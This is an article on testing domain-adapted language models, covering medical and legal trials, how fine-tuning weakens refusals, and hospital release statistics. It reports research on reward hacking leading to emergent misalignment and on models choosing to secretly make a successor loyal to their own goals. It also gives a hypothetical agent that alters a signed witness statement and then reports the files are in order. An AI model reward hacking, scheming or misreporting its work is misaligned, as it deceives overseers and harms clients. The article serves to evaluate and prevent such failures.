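These experiments show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to help its user. In the trial with the public, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so perfect medical knowledge could have raised their score by only about 5 percentage points. Participants using the models scored more than 60 points lower than the models alone. More knowledge might have helped more with choosing an action, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time.

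Adapted models often start from models like these, and Bean and colleagues included Llama 3 partly because developers are likely to build medical models on it. Continued pretraining on articles or manuals gives a model little practice at asking a user for missing facts, so any weakness in the starting model will probably remain and could get worse. In the CapTrack study, the Llama models became worse at keeping track of a conversation after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, although this is a different kind of training from continued pretraining.

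Adaptation could also help. Clinical notes often record that a patient with back pain has no numbness and no trouble passing urine, and a model trained on thousands of such notes may learn which questions to ask. The three experiments can't show whether the harm or the benefit is larger, because none compared an adapted model with its starting model.

Results also depend on who the users are. A technician who works with pumps every day will probably describe a fault more fully than a member of the public describes a headache, and may be better at spotting bad advice. The results from the public trial shouldn't be applied to professionals without a test that includes them.

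None of these studies observed a domain-adapted model in ordinary use. The faults described earlier, such as the German model's mixing of languages and the misinformation in the Hitachi model's answers, appeared in tests, not in records of harm to users. The tests show that adapted models can fail in these ways, but not how often they do in practice.

### Thomson's blind comparison

Thomson Reuters tested a domain-adapted model with legal professionals. Chen and colleagues had 35 attorney editors write requests like those in their daily work, 2,009 of them legal and 1,026 general. For each request, an editor saw two anonymous responses in random order, one from the larger Thomson model and one from a randomly chosen competitor, and picked the better one or neither. The table leaves out ties, where the editor picked neither.

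| Competitor | Legal: Thomson preferred | Legal: competitor preferred | General: Thomson preferred | General: competitor preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 29% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 28% | 43% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 33% | 47% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 30% | 50% | 31% |

The editors also rated each response separately. On legal requests, Thomson's responses scored 5 to 10 points higher than its competitors' for completeness and 6 to 9 points higher for usefulness, out of 100. For legal soundness, Thomson's scores ranged from 1.2 points below its competitors' to 2.4 points above. The editors therefore seem to have preferred Thomson mainly because its answers covered more, not because they were more often right about the law.

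The study compared whole systems. Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the competitors searched the open web. An unadapted model with the same databases might have won just as often. The blinding may also have been imperfect. In a sample research report from an early version of Thomson, the citations link to Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. If the responses in this study contained the same kind of links, the editors could have guessed which system wrote them.

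Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much the tools contributed by comparing the full system with reduced versions. On legal requests, the editors preferred the full system to a version with only news search by 57% to 24%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the missing legal tools. But the editors were almost evenly split, 41% to 40%, between the full system and a version labelled as the model alone. If the legal tools had made most of the difference, removing every tool should have done at least as much harm as removing all but news search. Perhaps news results distracted the model from legal questions. The full system also had detailed instructions, so the versions may have differed in more than their tools.

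The editors never rated Thomson's starting model, Qwen3.5-397B, but other tests in the report compare the two models. On a benchmark of legal questions from people, the score rose from 86.7% to 89.2%. In a customer-service test with tools and a simulated telecom customer, both scored 98.3%, which left almost no room to show an improvement. These comparisons reflect all of Thomson's training, not just the continued pretraining.

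Only 16% of the requests in the editors' study, about 490, involved more than one message, and the published win rates don't separate them from the single-message requests. Lawyers are also more likely than most people to know which facts are needed to answer a legal question. To find out whether adaptation helps in conversation, Thomson Reuters could give Qwen3.5-397B the same databases and instructions as its adapted model, and have people without legal training bring their problems to both.

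## Checking whether safety behaviour survives

The attorney editors in Thomson Reuters' study asked for legitimate help, so their ratings don't measure how the model handles requests it should decline. The legal model described at the start drafted a false witness statement after training on court filings, yet it could still do well on held-out filings, a bar exam and a comparison of ordinary answers. Only a test that includes improper requests would reveal the change.

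### Why harmless text can weaken refusals

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in post-training, which rewards them for refusing. Continued pretraining has no such reward, so a weight change that helps the model predict court filings lowers the loss even if it also makes refusals less likely.

A short calculation shows the effect of one training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the domain text, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and let s be the gradient of the loss on a set of proper refusals. Training moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on the refusals then changes by

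ΔL_refusal ≈ −η (g · s),

where g · s is the dot product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the step happens to strengthen refusals, and if it is negative, the step weakens them. Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (3, −2) and s = (0, 1). The dot product is −2, so the step raises the refusal loss by 2η, although the text contained nothing harmful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise attributes the damage to the weight changes that harmless data causes, not to its content.

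Refusals may be unusually easy to disturb. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier work that found safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a small shift in how a model begins its answers could greatly affect whether it refuses. Other behaviours learned in post-training are no better protected. A medical model might stop urging a patient to call an ambulance, or start guessing at a dose where it used to say it was unsure.

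### Measurements from fine-tuning

Most of the measurements come from supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers, not from continued pretraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on even harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones does.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of safety behaviour as forgetting and tested remedies from research on forgetting. They first gave Llama-2 7B safety training with 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked risky. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 film reviews to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 coding tasks. The table shows how often each resulting model gave an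 unsafe answer to a harmful request, as judged by a safety classifier and averaged over three test sets.

| Training method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| Merging with the safety-trained model | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
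| Penalty for changing internal representations | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Removing the harmful part of each step | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Replaying stored refusals | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The paper shows the rates before fine-tuning only in a plot, but they were lower in every case. The harm varied greatly between datasets, so a developer can't rely on a figure from another project. Fine-tuning on film reviews may have done less damage because the model only had to produce a label, although the study did not test this.

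The method that removes part of each step follows directly from the calculation above. When g · s is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g · s / |s|²) s,

which turns (3, −2) into (3, 0) in the example. The step still improves the task but no longer raises the refusal loss, at least to a first approximation. The replay method is a stricter form of ordinary replay. It trains the model to reproduce the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible token, not just the text of the refusal. For mathematics, it needed only 250 stored examples.

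Replaying refusals also made models refuse more harmless requests that looked risky, an effect the table doesn't show. In a harder version of the experiment, with some harmful examples in the training data, models trained with replay refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of these requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A criminal lawyer who asks how investigators detect forged statements needs an answer, so a refusal test should include harmless requests of this kind.

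Guo and colleagues measured how a model's safety changes as a developer adapts it to several fields in turn. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples from each field, using low-rank adaptation. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100 and averages truthfulness, freedom from social bias, and the rate of refusing harmful requests. The table shows the Llama model's score after fine-tuning on each field.

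| Last field added | Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% safety examples mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

After the first three fields, ordinary fine-tuning had cut the safety score by more than half, while the MMLU exam score had fallen only from 46.1 to 44.8. The Mistral model's safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2, and its MMLU score from 56.3 to 54.9. In the Llama model, the order of the three fields made little difference. A developer who adds one field at a time and compares each version only with the one before could accept several moderate losses without noticing the total loss.

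The average doesn't show which safety behaviour changed. A fall from 91.4 to 43.6 means that the three scores it combines lost about 143 points in total. The refusal score can account for at most 100 of those, so the truthfulness and bias scores together must have lost at least 43.

SafeAnchor finds the directions in the added weights that most affect the model's replies to 500 safety examples, about eight per layer. It removes most of each update's component along those directions and penalises changes in the model's replies to the same examples. After training on each field, it tests refusals on separate prompts and retrains the model briefly if the score has fallen by more than 5%. After three fields, the Llama model's average score on the fields themselves was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

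One result is hard to reconcile with this procedure. Guo and colleagues give the threshold for retraining as 86.83 and report that every retrained model ended above it, but the average safety score after the third field was 85.2. The check might use a different scale from the overall score, but the paper starts both at 91.4. An independent run would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the method.

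### Domain models trained on documents

Continued pretraining could do less damage than these experiments suggest, because thousands of fine-tuning examples may teach a model to answer every request, and training on court filings doesn't teach that. But it could also do more, because it usually changes all the weights and uses billions of tokens, whereas both fine-tuning studies used low-rank adaptation on a few thousand examples.

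The obvious test is to train an instruction-tuned model on raw medical or legal text and compare its refusals before and after, but published results of that kind are hard to find. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It tests specialised models on 3,000 hazardous requests from six scientific fields, including medicine and pharmacology, and describes open, domain-specialised models as markedly under-aligned. However, general models also did badly, with DeepSeek-R1 giving harmful answers to 84.9% of the requests and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. These rates don't apply to harmful requests in general, because the benchmark includes only requests that could draw a harmful answer from at least one small model. A specialised model's score therefore has to be compared with its starting model's to show what adaptation changed.

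SoSBench is still useful for choosing test questions, because many of its requests use technical names that a general safety test would leave out. A model may refuse a crude request but answer the same request when it is phrased in professional language. Adaptation makes the model better at understanding that language, so a hospital or law firm needs to test with improper requests written the way its own staff would write them.

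Some specialised models never learned to refuse harmful requests, so specialisation could not have removed that behaviour. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) tested a medical and a financial model that another team had built from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Both were less safe than Meta's instruction-tuned version, but neither had been through its safety training. Adding an instruction vector from Meta's model to each specialised model, as in the method described earlier, raised safety to the level of Meta's model with little loss on medical or financial tests.

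Spherical interpolation between the specialised and instruction-tuned models scored about 10% lower on safety than this method. But this method damaged both safety and mathematical skill when applied to a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. A developer who uses merging to restore refusals therefore has to test the merged model itself.

### Differences that appear only in the last stage

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied continued pretraining in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, although not on text from a specialised field such as medicine or law. They made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as educational web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained descriptions of harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and criticisms or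 revisions of those replies.

All six copies then went through the same two stages of post-training. Instruction fine-tuning included examples of refusals. Preference training used 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness and did not target safety.

After instruction fine-tuning, the copy whose pretraining ended with web pages and the copy whose pretraining ended with safety text scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Preference training then lowered the percentage of harmful requests that each copy refused, but by different amounts. The table shows these falls, averaged over three runs.

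| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The two copies would have looked equally safe on a refusal test after instruction fine-tuning, because that stage had just trained both to give the same refusals. The test measures how often a model refuses now, not how easily the next round of training will change that. In the earlier calculation, two models can have the same refusal loss but different values of g · s, so the same update affects them differently.

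The last stage of training can reduce refusal even when its task has nothing to do with safety. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach the two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

The order of the documents mattered too. In another comparison, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. After preference training, the copy that got the safety text last had lost an average of 20.9 points, against 35.9 for the copy that got it first. In a domain adaptation from base weights, the field's documents normally come last. Lu and colleagues found that mathematics and a second kind of web text did not protect refusals, so there is little reason to expect court filings to protect them. Text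 about how AI systems ought to behave gave no consistent protection either, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

The average protection was smaller when the model had already been trained on more text. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion, but only 3.0 when they followed 504 billion, with a standard deviation of 4.5 between runs. After 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5. A 9.5-billion-token corpus like that of Doll and colleagues would add about 0.1% to the training data of a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Results at that share were mixed, since a smaller amount of safety text added after 49 billion tokens still had a clear effect.

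Adding safety text does not fully solve the problem. The copy trained on it also refused more harmless requests, and a harm classifier detected at most a weak difference between its answers and those of the copy trained on web text.

Lu and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of each reply. For their models, this method agreed with a trained classifier on 97% to 99% of replies. It might work less well on an adapted model that mixes languages or words its refusals in legal language. A classifier for harmful content can mistakenly rate an incoherent reply as safe, although the model never declined the request. Someone should therefore read a sample of the replies before comparing the rates.

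A team that adapts base weights should repeat the refusal test after every later stage, including a short run that only fixes the output format. A team that merges models and then post-trains the result further, as Thomson Reuters did, can't rely on testing only the merged model.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Text can also affect a model's conduct by describing how AI systems act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), including Kyle O'Brien, whose advice on replay came up earlier, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well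 for the other.

The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

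| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and that effect carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. All the models then went through the same post-training, which included about 176,000 safety examples. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

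When the bad examples had been spread throughout pretraining, post-training removed their harm, and the model ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. But in other versions of the experiment, bad examples introduced only late in pretraining left a lasting increase in misalignment. Late introduction is more relevant to a developer who trains an existing model on new documents.

In the same study, an otherwise ordinary model was also given a short run of continued pretraining on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI and half replay. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% in the same comparison for a model trained on about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

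Other studies report benefits from adding safety material before post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using filtered data, rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals. This cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models to reflect on whether their responses were safe. Later fine-tuning quickly erased this habit in models that had learned it only in post-training, but it survived better in models that had also learned it in pretraining.

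The effects in *Alignment Pretraining* are strikingly large, but choosing between two written options is very different from acting on a choice. Tice and colleagues say that their models were too weak for tests with tools or long tasks. They also ran each version only once, because of the cost. Most pump manuals and clinical notes barely mention AI, so training on them may have little effect of this kind. News archives and court decisions about AI could contain much more discussion of it. The study does not establish whether accounts of human misconduct, which are common in court records, would affect a model in the same way.

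### Chat tests and agentic tests

An agentic test gives the model a task to carry out, usually with tools such as a file system or a web browser, and can reveal bad behaviour that a chat test misses. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) found that after safety training on chat-style prompts, a model looked aligned on chat-style questions but still behaved badly in agentic tasks.

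In one version of the experiment, the researchers continued the model's pretraining on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing what the task intended. In another version, they put the information in the prompt instead. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it was rewarded for using such shortcuts, and it went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Because the model was rewarded for acting on what it had learned about reward hacking, the study is not evidence that training on a company's documents alone would make a model behave this way.

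The experiment's realism is debatable. The researchers told the model about the shortcuts, so the results don't measure how often the problem would arise unprompted. But the coding tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, later reproduced both versions of the experiment and also reported some misalignment of this kind. They published their code and some of the trained models, so other researchers can check the result.

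Safety training that consists mostly of conversations gives a model little practice at recognising a harmful request inside a longer task, and continued pretraining on documents doesn't supply that practice either. Suppose a law firm connects its adapted model to a document system. In chat, the model refuses to write a false witness statement. Later, it is given twelve filing tasks, and the seventh is to change the date in a signed statement to match the client's account. The model completes all twelve, including the date change, and reports that the files are in order.

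A developer can build such a test with invented files in a closed copy of the system and run both the starting and adapted models on the same lists. The score should depend on whether the signed statement changed, not on what the model wrote about it. On a benchmark that counts only completed tasks, the model would get full marks for altering the statement.

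## Deciding whether the adapted model is ready

Suppose a hospital has trained an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of medical articles and the hospital's own guidelines and formulary, which lists the drugs it stocks and how to dose them. Nurses, junior doctors and pharmacists will ask the model about 10,000 questions a year. Patients won't use it, and it can't write to medical records. The case and its figures are invented, except for figures from named studies.

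What to test depends on the intended use. A model that can't change records doesn't need an agentic test like the one with the altered witness statement, but a model that staff consult about drugs must get doses right. The hospital should list the failures that matter before anyone sees a score, because it is tempting afterwards to list only the failures the model doesn't have.

### Matching failures to tests

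The table gives the cheapest test that could reveal each failure on the hospital's list, along with a common test that would miss it.

| Failure | Test that misses it | Test that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong dose in a fluent answer | Loss on held-out text, or a judge's overall preference | Written answers marked against the correct dose |
| Doesn't know the hospital's own rules | Public medical exam | New questions that staff write from the guidelines |
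| Repeats an old dose after the formulary changes | Questions about the current formulary | The same questions, with an altered formulary page in the prompt |
| Doesn't ask for a missing fact, such as kidney function | Exam questions that supply every fact | Scripted conversations that each hide one fact |
| Runs on, repeats itself or mixes languages | Perplexity, or the probability of each answer letter | A few hundred live replies, checked by a program |
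| Helps with an improper request, or refuses a proper one | Ratings of ordinary answers | Refusal test in the staff's own language, with harmless lookalikes |
| Gives a correct answer that staff misread | Any test with simulated users | Trial with real staff |
| Fails when connected to hospital systems | Any test on prepared questions | Shadow run on live questions |

The hospital can save money by running the cheapest tests first. A program can check for runaway replies overnight, and if the model fails, the developers can repair it before a pharmacist spends an hour reading its answers.

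Every test should use the same chat template, system prompt, decoding settings and tools that staff will use. Suppose that when the model states a dose, it gives the correct number a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely number, so a test that uses it will show no error, however many times the question is repeated. If the hospital then releases the model with sampling at a temperature of 1, about three in ten staff who ask that question will get the wrong dose.

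### What the model has to beat

The hospital should compare the adapted model, on the same questions, with the starting model, the starting model with retrieval, and a current general model that it could realistically use instead. The comparison with the starting model shows what the training changed. Adding retrieval shows whether the hospital could have got the same benefit by putting the right page in the prompt. The general model is included because one released during the training may now perform better than the adapted model. The hospital should use each model's own chat template and put equal effort into finding a good prompt for each, since Jeong and colleagues found that a prompt chosen to suit the adapted model could create an apparent gain.

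Retrieval is the strongest alternative to continued pretraining. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with continued pretraining on Wikipedia descriptions of events from 2024, which happened after the models' original training. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Starting model | After continued pretraining | Starting model with retrieval |
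|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% |

The comparison favours retrieval in several ways. Yang and colleagues trained only small added weights, on the original text without rewrites. They generated each question from a passage of about 200 tokens, so a single retrieved passage could contain everything needed to answer it. They mention solved examples only for the retrieval prompt, and these examples may have helped the models with the format.

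A more thorough form of continued pretraining came much closer to matching retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) generated extra passages from a small corpus, as described earlier, and training on them raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 39.5% to 56.2%. Retrieval raised the original model's accuracy by 20.9 points, to about 60.4%. Adding retrieval to the trained model gave better results than adding it to the original, so a hospital may gain from using both. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also reports that continued pretraining taught new facts to three families of models, although the gains for Llama models were limited.

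Retrieval helps less when the model already knows the subject or the search returns poor passages. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) found no consistent benefit from retrieval on healthcare exam questions, and smaller models tended to do worse when the passages were noisy or barely relevant. An 8-billion-parameter model could have the same problem. But a public exam mostly tests general medicine, and the hospital's own rules are unlikely to be in any model's original training data.

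Adaptation can also make a model worse at using retrieved pages. In one experiment in *Continual Pretraining on Encrypted Synthetic Data for Privacy-Preserving LLMs* (2026), retrieval raised the starting model's accuracy from 61.1% to 84.7%. For models further pretrained on text with all personal details encrypted, retrieval raised accuracy only from 56.9% to 62.5%, and many of these models did not follow the answer format specified in the prompt. A version trained with only names and locations encrypted did about as well as the starting model, so the unusual text was probably part of the cause. Even so, the hospital needs to test its adapted model with retrieval switched on.

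For this hospital, retrieval should come first. When a dose changes, staff can replace a formulary page in minutes, but an adapted model may keep the old dose in its weights until someone retrains it. In Hitachi's small test, adaptation did only slightly better than retrieval, and nearly all of the adapted model's useful answers contained misinformation. The hospital should therefore release the adapted model only if it clearly outperforms the starting model when both use the same retrieval.

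### How much a clean test proves

If the model fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Medical researchers call it the rule of three and use it for side effects that no participant in a drug trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

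| Conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

After 300 conversations without a failure, the hospital still can't rule out 100 failures a year. If one of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the failure. The hospital could tolerate 100 rambling replies a year, but not 100 tenfold overdoses. Even a test of 3,000 conversations with no overdoses can't rule out ten a year, so for an error this serious the hospital also needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. For example, a program could copy the dose from the formulary and display it next to the answer.

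The conversations also have to be independent. Repeating questions may add little, as with Hitachi's ten questions. If the hospital asks 30 questions ten times each, it may have only 30 independent results, in which case the bound rises from 1% to 10%.

The bound applies to real use only if the test set resembles it. Suppose pharmacists write all the test questions, in full sentences, and the model never fails on questions like these. In real use, a fifth of the questions come from nurses on night shifts, who use ward abbreviations, and the model gets 10% of those wrong. The overall failure rate is then 2%, twice the bound from 300 clean conversations. Adding more questions from pharmacists would make the bound more misleading, because 3,000 clean conversations would lower it to 0.1% while the real rate stayed at 2%.

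The bound also covers only the failures that someone notices. When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a rubric catches 60% of wrong doses, as in the earlier example with 50 altered answers, then detecting no errors in 300 answers puts the bound on the real rate at about 1.7% (3 / (300 × 0.6)).

### Comparing models on the same questions

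The hospital should compare the adapted model with a rival by giving both the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains this with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The 10-point difference would be better evidence that the second student is stronger if both had taken the same exam.

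Suppose that, with retrieval, the starting model answers 80% of staff questions correctly and the adapted model answers 85%. If each model were tested on a separate set of questions, the hospital would need about 900 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

If both models answer the same questions, only those that exactly one model gets right help to separate them. Let d be the share of such questions and δ the difference in accuracy. The number of questions needed is then about

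n = 7.85 · d / δ²,

which rearranges a formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026). If the adapted model corrects the starting model's answer on 9% of questions and spoils a correct one on 4%, d is 0.13 and δ is 0.05, so n is about 410. The hospital needs fewer than half as many questions for each model, and has about 820 answers to mark instead of 1,800. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving in real data. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, a paired test typically needed 2.15 times fewer questions.

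With 410 questions, the hospital would expect the adapted model to correct about 37 of the original model's answers and spoil about 16. If the two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any of those 53 questions, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A pharmacist should still read all 16 spoiled answers. If three of them contain dangerous doses, the hospital shouldn't release the model, whatever its average score.

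A paired test also gets less information from questions on the same topic than from unrelated ones. In one top ten, the test couldn't reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject giving similar results. The hospital should therefore spread its questions across departments rather than write 200 about blood thinners.

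Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of the chance variation in a model's answers. On a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing the two models' results on each question reduces the difference needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8, and that averaging as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeats don't test the model in new situations, so they can't replace new questions in the search for rare failures.

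### Releasing it in stages

Prepared questions can't show how the model will work with live hospital systems, so the next step is a shadow run, in which the model answers real questions but nobody sees or uses its replies. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes how Kwong and colleagues ran this kind of test on a predictive model, not a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in its first shadow run. After the team fixed the problems, it scored 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of shadow data.

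The hospital could pass the questions from its pharmacy advice line to the model for a month while pharmacists answer the callers as usual, then compare the two sets of answers. This would test the model on real questions at no risk to patients. But people may phrase their questions differently when typing to a model than when talking to a pharmacist. The callers also never see the model's replies, so the trial can't show how they would respond.

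Hospitals have little official guidance on how to carry out shadow runs. A review announced in February 2026 in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* found no clear guidelines for them and large differences in how teams carried them out.

The guidance for later stages is broader but not very specific. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* on 17 September 2025, according to the law firm Katten. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents local use. After release, hospitals should monitor a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients, check it again when the model changes, and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance gives no sample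 sizes or pass marks. A hospital that adapts its own model is in effect also the vendor, so it has to produce the test evidence itself.

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged release at Duke University's health system. The tool, Scout, answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source. It uses general GPT models with retrieval, not a domain-adapted model. Scout went through a randomised trial, a limited release that began with 213 users, and a security review before Duke offered it to 8,306 staff accounts in July 2026. Staff had to complete a short course first. Weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 within two weeks, so a fault that appeared once a week before the launch could have appeared several times a week afterwards.

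In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up incorrectly. They caught this serious fault before it could reach patients, but the summaries looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, and later applied this rule to every task. Testing also showed that Scout could, in principle, answer without evidence if retrieval failed at the wrong moment. The developers fixed this and added two automatic tests that run before every update.

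Duke also requires more evidence the more widely staff want to share a saved prompt. For use by up to about five people, answers must succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patient cases. For use by up to about 20 people, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety. These samples are small, and even if all 30 runs went well, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The thresholds are easier to defend for Scout, whose users can check each claim against the record, than for a model that answers from memory.

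The invented hospital could follow the same pattern by giving the model to 20 staff on two wards, with a link to the guideline page beside every answer. It should log each question, the retrieved pages, the full reply, the model version and the settings. If a pharmacist later finds a wrong dose, the hospital can search the log for everyone who received it.

### When to withdraw or retest it

The hospital should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model, because agreeing on a limit will be harder once staff rely on the model. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* likewise advises clinics to set thresholds for withdrawing a tool. A single wrong dose that could have seriously harmed a patient should be enough reason to withdraw the model.

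For less serious failures, a pharmacist could read 100 randomly chosen conversations a week. Suppose the hospital accepts a failure rate of 1% and investigates whenever the sample contains four or more failures. This rule will cause about one false alarm a year if the true rate stays at 1%, and will trigger an investigation in about three weeks out of four if the rate rises to 5%. The hospital also needs a fallback, such as the starting model with retrieval, and should test switching to it before release.

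If a language model helps mark the logged conversations, the hospital has to monitor that model too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends tracking its version and revalidating it periodically. Otherwise, an update to the marking model could look like a change in the adapted model.

The model must be tested again after any later change to its weights, even one that seems unrelated to the earlier failures. Such changes include merging, further instruction tuning and compressing the model to fit a smaller machine. The experiments on refusals showed that damage may not appear until after a later stage of training. A new system prompt, formulary or search tool can also change the answers. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises laboratories to consider revalidation after changes like these. After a small change to the prompt, the hospital could rerun the automatic checks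 and a sample of the dosing questions.

A test set becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between models. If the hospital tries 20 merge ratios on the same 410 questions and keeps the best, that ratio's score will probably be a little too high, because part of its lead was luck. The hospital should choose the ratio with one set of questions and make the final decision with another that the developers haven't used.

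### Whether the testing is worth its cost

One objection to all this testing is that it costs more than the training, and for this hospital it does. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 8 billion parameters and a billion tokens require about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 33 hours, which costs about $100 at $3 an hour. If a pharmacist costs $60 an hour and takes three minutes per answer, marking 820 answers takes 41 hours and costs about $2,500. Reading 300 longer conversations at five minutes each adds $1,500. In total, the testing costs about 40 times as much as the training run, even before a trial with staff.

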